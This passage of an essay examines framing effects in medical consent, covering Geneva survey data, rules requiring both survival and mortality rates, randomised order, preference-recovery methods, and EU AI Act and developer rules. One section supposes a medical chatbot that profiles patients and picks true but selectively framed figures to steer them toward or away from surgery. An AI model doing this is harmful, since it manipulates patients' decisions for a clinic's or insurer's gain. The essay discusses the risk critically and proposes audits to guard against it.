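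These studies give Gigerenzer qualified support on risky choices. Stating both outcomes in both versions of a problem makes the versions much more alike, so it isn't surprising that people respond to them similarly. Language models did the same when the question stated both probabilities.

### What doctors and patients in Geneva made of all the figures

If a combined message were neutral in the sense of lying halfway between the two frames, people who read it should respond about halfway between the groups who read only one frame. A randomised study by Perneger and Agoritsas lets us check this. They posted a short scenario to every practising doctor they could identify in the canton of Geneva and to patients recently discharged from hospital, and got usable answers from 1,439 doctors and 1,121 patients. In the scenario, a trial had found that fewer patients died on a new drug than on an old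 one, but that the new drug caused more digestive side effects.

Each person read the result in one format and compared the drugs on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who rated the new drug better.

| Format | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% on the new drug, 94% on the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% on the new drug, 6% on the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative reduction: mortality lower by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
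| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The doctors were as susceptible as the patients, which surprised Perneger and Agoritsas. They had expected doctors to be better at working out the number of deaths from the number of survivors, and to be less impressed by a relative reduction with no baseline. The mortality frame also made the drug look better, whereas in the lung cancer experiment it made surgery look worse. This is probably because the question was about the difference between two drugs, and a change from 6 to 4 looks larger than a change from 94 to 96.

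The results for the combined format were statistically indistinguishable from those for the mortality frame and clearly different from those for the other two formats. They were roughly ten points above the midpoint between the survival and mortality results, which was about 60% for doctors and 59% for patients.

Perneger and Agoritsas treated the combined format as the best available guide to what people would think if fully informed. By that standard, mortality figures were the least biased single format, survival figures made people too pessimistic about the drug, and the relative reduction made them far too optimistic. This evidence is useful to a regulator who needs a default frame and accepts the standard. But they also say that all the responses are equally valid on their face, because all the figures are correct.

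The combined format contained the relative reduction as well as the survival and mortality frames. The plain average of the three single formats is 71.3% for doctors and 69.3% for patients, within two points of what the combined format produced. So people may have ignored the survival figures and followed the mortality ones, or they may have given all three some weight, with the dramatic "by a third" raising the average. The study can't be used to decide between these explanations, because nobody saw survival and mortality without the relative reduction. It is therefore weaker evidence about a strict both-frames rule than it first appears.

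In other experiments, the effect of showing both frames did not always fall between the effects of showing each alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who read both survival and mortality rates, or survival rates alone, chose surgery more readily than those who read mortality rates alone. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2002 that people shown survival and mortality curves together made much the same decisions about preventive surgery as people shown survival curves alone. When Peters and colleagues described a drug's side effects in 2010, the effect of the combined version did fall between those of the single frames.

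Some of this variety may come from misunderstanding. In the lung cancer problem, some readers mistakenly added up the running totals of deaths, and survival figures printed alongside could have alerted them to the error. When the mortality frame misleads people like this, adding the survival frame should move their answers towards those given under the survival frame alone. There seems to be no general rule about which frame has more influence when both are clear, so a hospital that switches to giving both rates can't assume that acceptance of an operation will fall halfway between the levels seen with each rate alone.

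The extra figures may also change people's decisions. Carling and colleagues gave people one description of their risk of heart disease or stroke and compared their first decisions with those they made when fully informed. Between 19% and 28% changed their decision, depending on which description they had seen first, though some of these changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

### The figure that comes first

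The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp proposed that doctors disclose all the relevant frames. Chwang objects by drawing on a suggestion from Hanna, and separately from Miller and Gelinas, that patients may cling to whichever description they hear first. A patient might agree after hearing "90% survival, 10% mortality" and refuse after hearing "10% mortality, 90% survival", so disclosing both frames only replaces them with two longer ones.

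In one of Gamliel and Kreiner's experiments with charts, a framing effect remained when the text gave both outcomes without a chart. The studies Gigerenzer cites suggest otherwise. The order of the two outcomes probably matters in some settings and not in others, and even where it matters, its effect could be much smaller than the effect of hearing one figure alone.

Defenders of the rule can accept that much, because a rule that reduced the influence of wording from 20 patients in 100 to 6 would still be worth having. But they can't claim, as Gigerenzer originally did, that giving both rates frees the doctor from choosing a frame. A picture can show the two outcomes at once, but someone still has to choose its colours and layout.

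### One word that outweighs the rest

Chwang's other objection would apply even if order had no effect. A naturally pessimistic patient who would refuse the operation on reflection might become too hopeful whenever anyone says "survival". This patient would agree to the operation whether the word came first or second, so reversing the order would not reveal that the patient doesn't really want it.

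The consumer organisation that opposed "lean" made a similar point about beef. The Geneva results might be another example, with "mortality" as the dominant word, but the relative reduction could explain them equally well.

Chwang presents the pessimist as a possibility and doesn't estimate how many such patients exist. A regulator also couldn't help them much by going back to one frame. Banning "survival" would protect the pessimist, but a patient who panics at "mortality" would then hear only that word. Giving both words at least ensures that neither patient hears only the misleading one. The objection does show that a hospital can't certify its leaflet by testing the two orders and finding no difference.

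### Too many numbers

Requiring both frames also doubles the number of figures. The Health Quality & Safety Commission recommends giving both frames, but it also recommends cutting the information as far as possible, because people who receive more of it find it harder to concentrate on what matters for their decision.

In a 2010 study of risk graphics, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues tested leaving figures out. According to PIF's summary, omitting redundant mortality statistics can be an effective way to communicate risk and may be preferable in visual formats such as pictographs, which show each patient as a small symbol. In a pictograph with 90 of its 100 symbols filled in, a separate mortality figure repeats what the reader can already see, which it would not do beside a sentence reading only "90 survive". The study therefore supports dropping the second number only when a picture already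 supplies it, which fits NICE's advice to combine numbers and pictures.

The burden of using several frames also depends on how many facts there are. A packet of beef has room for two percentages, but a consent form that lists ten complications would need twenty figures, and a patient who loses track of them may be worse off than one who read ten. A hospital could limit the rule to the two or three facts most likely to decide the matter. It would then have to choose those facts, and patients would infer from its choice what to worry about.

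For treatments with more than two outcomes, the rule should require a complete list of outcomes instead of a pair of opposites. In the earlier example, 75 patients in 100 recover fully, 15 survive with a disability and 10 die. Stating every possible grouping with its complement would take three pairs of numbers. Listing the three outcomes is much simpler, and a reader can work out any grouping by addition. The list must still be put in some order, however, and there are six possible orders for three outcomes.

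### How many leaflets one rule allows

Suppose a leaflet contains ten facts, each with two outcomes, and the hospital states every one of them both ways. For each fact, either the good outcome or the bad one comes first. That makes

2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024

patterns, all of which comply with the rule. If the hospital had to state each fact only one way and could pick the frame, there would also be 1,024 patterns. The rule hasn't reduced the number of choices. It has replaced choices about what to mention with choices about what to mention first, which is an improvement only to the extent that order has less influence.

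The count also leaves out the order of the facts. Ten facts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, which brings the total to about 3.7 billion leaflets with identical content.

Testing them all is not feasible. Perneger and Agoritsas calculated that they needed 220 people per format to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75%. At that rate, the 1,024 patterns alone would take 225,280 readers. A hospital could use far fewer by randomizing which outcome comes first for each fact separately, then comparing, one fact at a time, the readers who saw the good outcome first with those who saw the bad one first. About 440 readers would give 220 on each side of every comparison. But detecting smaller effects would take more people, and the method could miss effects that depend on a combination, such as two facts that frighten patients only when both begin with the bad outcome.

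The rule could fix the order, for example by requiring the bad outcome first every time. That picks one pattern out of 1,024, and someone has to justify the choice. The possible reasons are the same as for a default frame (custom, comprehension, the speaker's interests) and have the same weaknesses.

### Putting the figures in random order

A hospital that can't justify putting either rate first could choose the order at random. In the earlier example, 60 patients in 100 accept the operation whichever leaflet they read, 20 refuse whichever they read, and 20 accept only if they read about survival. Suppose the hospital now gives everyone both rates, and the 80 whose choice didn't depend on the leaflet choose as before. Of the other 20, suppose eight accept whichever rate comes first, six refuse whichever comes first, and six accept only if survival comes first.

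| Leaflet | Patients who accept |
|---|---|
| Survival rate only | 80 |
| Mortality rate only | 60 |
| Both rates, survival first | 74 |
| Both rates, mortality first | 68 |
| Both rates, order chosen at random | 71 on average |

Giving both rates has cut the gap from 20 patients to six. Randomizing the order then stops anyone from exploiting the remaining gap, since a hospital that earns money from operations can't put the survival rate first for every patient. Patients who know the order was random also have no reason to take it as a hint. If the hospital records which order each patient saw, it can keep measuring how much the order matters without running a separate study.

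The hospital has to randomise the order separately for each patient. Among 100,000 patients in the same proportions, 6,000 would make a choice that depends on the order. With separate coin tosses, about 3,000 of them would accept, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 100. If the hospital tossed one coin and printed a single leaflet, either all 6,000 would accept or all 6,000 would decline.

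Random order does very little for one of those patients. The patient still sees only one order and would have decided differently after seeing the other, but a coin toss now picks the order instead of the surgeon's habit. Random order protects patients somewhat more in a leaflet with ten facts. The chance that all ten begin with the good outcome is 1 in 1,024, and about 89% of leaflets will have between three and seven that do, so few patients will read a thoroughly one-sided sequence. The hospital could guarantee a mixture by putting the good outcome first for exactly five of the ten facts. Neither method helps if the patient's decision depends on one fact, such as the death rate.

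Random order suits a referendum much better. If two voters in 100 pick whichever option the question names first, a ballot that always begins with "remain" gives that side both votes. Printing "leave" first on half the ballots would split those votes evenly. The order would still sway both voters, but only the total matters in a referendum. Patients live with their own decisions, so one patient's mistaken refusal doesn't offset another's mistaken operation.

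## Rules that judge a frame by its effect on the listener

A rule can judge a frame by its effect on people's choices instead of prescribing words. A tolerance rule limits how far choices may differ between equivalent frames. A best-frame rule requires the speaker to use whichever frame leads listeners to choose the option they themselves prefer.

A hospital could satisfy one of these rules and break the other. In the 100-patient example, 80 patients accept the operation after reading the survival leaflet and 60 after reading the mortality leaflet. That 20-point gap would violate a strict tolerance rule. But the survival leaflet might still be the best available frame if most of the 20 patients whose choice depends on the leaflet would want the operation on reflection.

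### Limiting the gap between frames

Let *p*(*f*) be the probability that a listener accepts the operation after seeing frame *f*, and let *F* be the set of equivalent frames. The tolerance rule requires

max *p*(*f*) − min *p*(*f*) ≤ *t*,

where the maximum and minimum are taken over all the frames in *F*, and *t* is the largest gap the rule allows. If *t* is 5 percentage points, the two leaflets fail.

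Hwang and colleagues used a similar measure on language models. For each pair of wordings, they added up the absolute changes in the probability of each option. With two options this sum is twice the gap, so their threshold of 0.3 for a meaningful shift corresponds to a gap of 15 points. They also counted how often the model's most frequent answer changed, a count that includes a move from 51% to 49% but not one from 95% to 60%. When they paraphrased scenarios, only about a fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's changes of answer involved a meaningful shift, compared with about three-quarters when they retold the scenarios in terms of particular values. A tolerance rule should therefore use probabilities rather than a count of changed answers.

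A hospital that swaps the survival leaflet for the mortality leaflet changes how many patients accept, but not the 20-point gap between the two leaflets. To comply, it could instead use only presentations that have similar effects, such as leaflets that give both rates. In the earlier example, reversing the order of the rates changed six patients' decisions. The hospital could also help patients decide in a way that makes the wording matter less. Chwang's test of consent is close to a tolerance of zero, applied to each patient who agrees.

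The result also depends on who chooses the frames in *F*. Adding a frame can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a hospital that tests two nearly identical leaflets will pass easily. An outside body would have to choose the frames. Even then, the gap in the averages can be small because patients who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

A more serious weakness is that very strong influence can pass the test. Suppose the hospital puts a photograph of a grateful survivor on the front of both leaflets, and 95 patients now accept whichever one they read. The gap between the leaflets is zero, but at least 15 of the 20 patients who would have refused after either of the original leaflets now accept. A tolerance rule therefore also needs limits on the rest of the message.

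### Choosing the frame that serves the listener

A best-frame rule would rule out the photograph if those 15 patients really preferred to refuse. To apply the rule, the hospital has to know what patients prefer, and the result depends on which patients it considers.

Suppose a fraction *q* of the 20 frame-dependent patients would prefer the operation, and the other 80 patients choose what they prefer whichever leaflet they read. Then 80 + 20*q* patients get their preferred option with the survival leaflet, and 80 + 20(1 − *q*) get it with the mortality leaflet. The survival leaflet is better whenever *q* is more than a half. The preferences of the 80 consistent choosers don't affect this comparison.

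Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, makes this argument for policy in general, using examples such as whether a medicine's packaging should give its success rate or its failure rate. Sunstein and Thaler had suggested following the majority's choice or picking the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. Goldin objects that both methods follow the preferences of the consistent choosers. In our example, a majority accepts the operation after either leaflet, which seems to favour the survival leaflet. But if only five of the 20 frame-dependent patients want the operation, 85 patients choose what they want with the survival leaflet and 95 do with the mortality leaflet.

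Goldin acknowledges that the direction is easier to choose when experts have good reason to think one option is better, as many believe is the case with saving more for retirement, or when the decision greatly affects other people, as with organ donation. Most decisions about surgery meet neither condition.

### Recovering preferences from choices

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, which doesn't work for someone who chooses differently under each frame. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much can still be learned when each person sees only one frame. Their method makes four assumptions:

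- the frame doesn't change which option a person prefers
- the people who see each frame are comparable, as they would be if a coin toss decided who saw which
- anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option
- the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction

Let *Y*₁ be the share who accept under the favourable frame and *Y*₀ the share who accept under the unfavourable one. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer to accept is

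*Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁).

For the two leaflets, this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. The formula works because, under the fourth assumption, anyone who accepts after reading "10% die" would also have accepted after reading "90% survive". So the 60% who accept after the mortality leaflet consistently prefer the operation, and the 20% who refuse after the survival leaflet consistently prefer to refuse it. Together these groups make up 80% of patients, and three-quarters of that 80% want the operation.

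Each assumption could fail. A patient who takes the surgeon's wording as a recommendation may have reason to prefer a different option, so the wording wouldn't count as a frame in this sense. Patients who share a mistaken fear of anaesthetics might consistently refuse an operation they would want if they knew more. The fourth assumption fails if some patients accept only after reading "10% die", perhaps because they trust a blunt surgeon. If ten patients in 100 do this, the formula wrongly counts them as consistent. The true figures would be 50 consistent acceptors and ten consistent refusers, and the share would be 83% instead of 75%. In general, Goldin and Reck prove that when the formula gives more than a half, this kind of error can only make the result too low.

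#### The other 20 patients

The hospital can't use the 75% to choose a leaflet, because the figure describes only patients whom the leaflets don't affect. The data are compatible with all or none of the 20 frame-dependent patients wanting the operation, so the share of all patients who prefer it is between 60% and 80%. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 40% and 100%, and most patients could accept after either leaflet even though most would prefer to refuse.

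The 20 may differ from everyone else, so we can't assume that 15 of them want the operation. Experience may make people both less sensitive to wording and more likely to want a particular option. People may also think harder when they have more at stake. Patients who badly need the operation might then choose it consistently, while those with little to gain choose whichever option the leaflet's wording favours. Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default in workplace pensions was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol.

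One remedy is to compare frame-dependent patients with consistent patients who resemble them. Suppose half the patients are under 60, and acceptance depends on age as follows.

| Age | Accept, survival leaflet | Accept, mortality leaflet | Frame-dependent | Consistent patients who prefer the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 60 and over | 70% | 40% | 30% | 57% |
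| All | 80% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Of the 20 frame-dependent patients in 100, 15 are in the older group. If the frame-dependent patients in each group have the same preferences as the consistent ones, about 13 of the 20 want the operation, not 15. That still favours the survival leaflet, but in another hospital the adjustment could reverse the answer. The hospital also has to assume that no factor besides age, such as how frightened patients are, matters.

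Goldin suggests another method for when researchers have a setting in which everybody chooses what they really prefer. If 72 of 100 patients accept in that setting, and 60 of them are consistent acceptors, then 12 of the 20 frame-dependent patients want the operation. In the earlier example, 72 patients accepted after seeing a pie chart. But the calculation works only if patients who see the chart choose what they really prefer, and we had no reason to think they did.

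### What a benevolent adviser must know

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that never overrules people's choices and does not require working out what the frame-dependent patients really prefer. Roughly, one option is better for someone than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. The operation is then better for the 60 patients who always accept it, and refusing is better for the 20 who never do. Neither option is better for the frame-dependent patients, so a best-frame rule has no better option to steer them toward. Bernheim and Rangel would accept that ambiguity.

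They do allow analysts to set aside choices that people made when confused or manipulated. In the lung cancer experiment, these might include the choices of readers who wrongly added up the cumulative deaths. The remaining choices may then agree across frames. But this doesn't help when patients understand both frames and still choose differently.

Bernheim and Rangel also suggest a way to decide which differences count as framing. They ask whether a difference would still matter to the person affected if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would matter just as much to its owner if someone else picked the car, so colour is a feature of the option. The wording a patient reads affects how the patient chooses, but not what it is like to have the operation, so on this test it is only a condition of the choice and counts as framing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may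 draw the line elsewhere.

In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2018) argue that whether an adviser can find the best frame by watching one person choose many times depends on how that person makes decisions. They compare two kinds of shopper.

One shopper would be satisfied with either of the two best products and buys whichever appears first. The order determines the choice between those two, so the adviser can never learn which is better, however many orderings the shopper sees.

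The other shopper uses a search engine that shows two products on each of two pages, and looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available. Suppose the adviser puts *a* and *b* on the first page and *c* and *d* on the second, then watches what the shopper buys as products sell out. The adviser learns that the shopper prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. Putting *a* and *d* on the first page instead shows the adviser that the shopper prefers *a* to *d* and *c* to *b*. The adviser now knows that *a* and *c* are the two best products and should share the first page, but not which of them the shopper prefers.

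Benkert and Netzer prove that enough observations will identify a best frame only if enough observations would also reveal the person's preferences. For the second shopper, two or three frames are enough. In harder cases, the number needed can grow with the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. All this assumes that the adviser already knows how the person makes decisions, but an adviser may not know which kind of shopper is on the website.

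A frame-dependent patient deciding whether to have an operation is more like the first shopper. The wording determines which of the two options the patient picks, so the adviser can't tell from that choice which option is better. The adviser needs other evidence and could ask, for instance, how much immediate risk the patient would accept for a better chance of living five years. Some patients will have no precise answer, and then even a perfectly informed adviser can't identify a best frame.

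### Predicting how people will react

The tolerance rule needs less information because it depends on what people choose, not what they ought to choose. A hospital can measure what patients choose after reading a printed leaflet. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so its developer would have to predict reactions to sentences that nobody has tested.

The developer could ask a language model to play the patient, but models differ in how they react to frames. Hwang and colleagues described the options in medical triage cases in terms of their short-term or long-term consequences. This changed 79% of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions and about 55% of those made by Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In moral dilemmas, the same kind of framing changed 26% of Qwen's decisions, 12% of Llama's and 10% of Mistral's. A developer's estimate of how sensitive patients are would therefore depend heavily on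 which model played them. These are small models, and larger ones may be better stand-ins, but the study didn't compare any model with people.

Chandramouli and Gernand's experiments included people, and models given no extra information shifted in the same direction as the students, but by more. This suggests that a model may predict which way a frame pushes people but would exaggerate how far. That matters for a tolerance rule, which depends on the size of the gap.

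Alessa and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that readers are affected whenever a summary is more positive or negative than its source. This let them check the text alone, without measuring its effect on readers. One of the remedies they tried made models less likely to use words with negative associations. That could help with news summaries that turned neutral interviews negative. But all four models turned negative interviews neutral more often than the reverse, and this remedy could make that worse.

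### The danger of steering

A system that can predict which frame serves a listener can usually also predict which frame will get the listener to do something else. Suppose a medical chatbot can tell which 12 of the 20 frame-dependent patients would want the operation. If it shows those 12 the survival leaflet and the other eight the mortality leaflet, all 100 patients choose the option they prefer, and 72 have the operation. A clinic that earns money from operations could have the chatbot show all 20 the survival leaflet, and 80 patients would accept. An insurer could reduce the number to 60 by having it show them the mortality leaflet. Every leaflet is true in all three cases, so nobody could detect the steering by inspecting leaflets one at a time.

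Defenders of nudging reply that the listener's own judgment should determine which way to nudge. Sunstein (2017) defends this standard in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* and discusses whether it means people's actual judgment or the one they would make with full information and no bias. Robert Sugden objects that appealing to people's hidden preferences is "straightforwardly paternalistic". The objection is strong in this setting because a frame-dependent patient would endorse one choice after one leaflet and the opposite choice after the other, so the chatbot has to decide which judgment counts. Its decision would be easier to defend if it told the patient about both leaflets and asked for their judgment.

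Liscow and Markovits propose taking the decision away from experts. Behavioural economists would inform representative groups of ordinary people about the evidence, including evidence about their own biases, and policymakers would use the groups' decisions as guidance. A group like this could choose a hospital's leaflet with more legitimacy than the hospital's managers. But it couldn't know what each of the 20 patients wants, and whoever briefs the group has to frame the briefing.

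The safest reply is to keep the system from choosing frames for individuals. A tolerance rule doesn't require a chatbot to assess what a patient should do, so it gives the developer no reason to profile each patient's weaknesses. The test results could still be used to steer patients, because they show which wording leads more of them to choose an operation. An independent auditor could hold those results, while the chatbot uses a fixed text or presents the frames in random order. The auditor could then examine thousands of conversations together. If the order is random, patients with generous insurance should hear the survival rate first about as often as anyone else.

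### What current rules for AI systems cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an outcome-level rule in law. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain AI systems that manipulate people, and the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
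- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have
- the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to

The European Commission reads "purposefully" to cover more than intentional manipulation. Manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, but the ban also applies when a system has learned such techniques from its training data without anyone intending it. The distortion doesn't have to be intended either. An effect is enough, and Freshfields notes that even a likely effect can count.

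A chatbot might tell every patient "90% survive", with the result that 20 in 100 accept an operation they would have refused after hearing "10% die". These patients have made a decision they wouldn't have made under the mortality frame. It is much less clear that the chatbot impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since they could work out the death rate by subtraction. An ordinary survival figure is also unlikely to count as a manipulative technique. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion has to go beyond lawful persuasion.

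The case would be stronger against a clinic whose chatbot learned which frame each patient was vulnerable to and used it to sell operations. Some patients would then undergo surgery they didn't want, which could well be a significant harm. Even so, the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

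The guidelines aren't binding, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* stresses that each case needs its own assessment. The bans became enforceable in August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had yet announced any enforcement, so nobody knows how a regulator would treat framing.

Developers' own rules rely more on intention. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbid the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids attempts to create false impressions, including through misleading framing or technically true statements. It also rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and treats influence that Claude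 would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. But it lets Claude choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead.

| Document | Text | Intention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, not particular wordings | Sufficient for the distortion condition, but not necessary | Distortion can count without intention; actual or likely significant harm is always required |
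| OpenAI's Model Spec | Names selective emphasis as a possible means of steering | Central: the assistant must not pursue its own agenda | No limit on how far wording may shift choices |
| Anthropic's constitution | Names misleading framing and technically true statements | Central: Claude must not try to mislead or exploit biases | No limit on how far wording may shift choices |

A model that habitually uses the phrase "90% survive" would probably comply with all three, even if this leads many more people to choose surgery. None of them contains a tolerance rule or requires a developer to measure how equivalent answers affect users.

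### Helping listeners resist the frame

A hospital can also narrow the gap by changing how patients decide. It could warn them that people accept surgery more often after reading about survival, or ask them to list the advantages and disadvantages before choosing. Making such a list eliminated the framing effect in one study that Chwang cites.

A list of advantages and disadvantages might make patients more consistent by helping them think, or by pushing all of them the same way. Goldin and Reck offer a way to tell the difference, which is to look for something, such as time pressure, that changes how sensitive people are to a frame without changing what they prefer. The list might qualify. Suppose a hospital randomly gives half its patients the list and gets these results.

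| | Accept, survival leaflet | Accept, mortality leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 80% | 60% |
| List that helps patients think | 73% | 69% |
| List that pushes patients | 90% | 88% |

With the helpful list, 69 patients in 100 accept after either leaflet and 27 refuse after either. Without a list, these figures were 60 and 20. So the list has made 16 of the 20 frame-dependent patients consistent. Nine of those 16 want the operation and seven don't. This is direct evidence of preferences that were previously hidden. It doesn't quite settle which leaflet is better, because four patients remain frame-dependent and the number who want the operation could be from nine to 13 of the 20.

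The other list narrows the gap further, to two points, but it must have done more than help patients think. If the 80 consistent patients had kept their original choices, acceptance would have stayed between 60% and 80%. Instead, at least ten patients who would have refused after either leaflet now accept. A hospital that looked only at the gap would pick the wrong list. Acceptance within the range doesn't prove that a list is harmless, though, because the list might still have determined what the other 20 patients chose.

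Warnings have a different risk. A patient who learns that the survival leaflet makes people more willing to have surgery may overcorrect and refuse the operation. The hospital can check for this too, because if patients overcorrect, more of them will accept surgery after reading the mortality leaflet than after reading the survival leaflet.

Instructions don't seem to work as well on language models. Hwang and colleagues tried prompts meant to promote objective reasoning, as well as simple adjustments to the models' internal activity. These interventions made the models more sensitive to framing. A more elaborate method, which tied the models' internal representations to stable values, did reduce the number of decisions that changed with the framing, but it also gives whoever picks the values influence over the answers.

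A seller who profits from a frame has little reason to offer a warning or a list, because customers who learn to resist the frame will also resist it next time. When the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, someone else would have to require or provide these remedies.

### Auditing a text rule with randomised frames

A rule about the text and a test of its effects can work together. The hospital might require every surgeon to give both rates, print them in a random order for each patient, and record the order and the decision. Surgeons can follow this rule without predicting its effect on patients, and auditors can use the records to measure how much the order still affects decisions. If the effect exceeds the tolerance, the hospital has to improve the leaflet, but no individual surgeon is at fault.

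In the previous section's example, 74 of 100 patients accepted the operation when the survival rate came first, and 68 accepted when the mortality rate came first. Goldin and Reck's formula gives 68 / (68 + 26), so about 72% of the consistent choosers want the operation. On the same assumptions, between 68% and 74% of all patients want it, a much narrower range than 60% to 80%. A text rule that reduces the framing effect therefore also makes it easier to learn what patients prefer.

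To be reasonably confident that a measured gap of six points is really below ten, the hospital needs about 1,000 patients for each order. If it compares many leaflets, the highest and lowest results will also differ by chance. For example, if ten leaflets all have a true acceptance rate of 70%, and 1,000 patients read each one, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is about 4.5 points. An auditor who set a tolerance of five points without allowing for this would fail many harmless sets of leaflets.

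Some influences, such as a strong reaction to the word "mortality", may also affect patients equally whichever rate they see first, and the audit can't detect these. Auditors should therefore sometimes test presentations that the rule doesn't permit, including charts and single rates. Giving real patients a leaflet that the hospital expects to mislead them would be hard to justify, so volunteers could make hypothetical choices instead. Those results would be less reliable, since people may be more easily swayed when nothing is at stake. The same scheme would suit a chatbot, because its developer can randomise the order of two figures across many conversations, though the developer may never learn what users decided.

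Random order works well for running the test but not always for making the final decision. Goldin and Reck point out that if officials randomise the wording of a referendum, the frame-dependent votes split evenly and pull the result towards 50%. Suppose 80% of voters are consistent and 70% of them support a proposal that needs two-thirds of the vote. If the other 20% follow the wording, support comes to 66% and the proposal narrowly fails, even though more than two-thirds of consistent voters support it. Goldin and Reck suggest that in such cases it may be best to count only the consistent voters' average choice. Officials would then have to estimate the result from a formula instead of adding up the ballots, which the losing side might find hard to accept.
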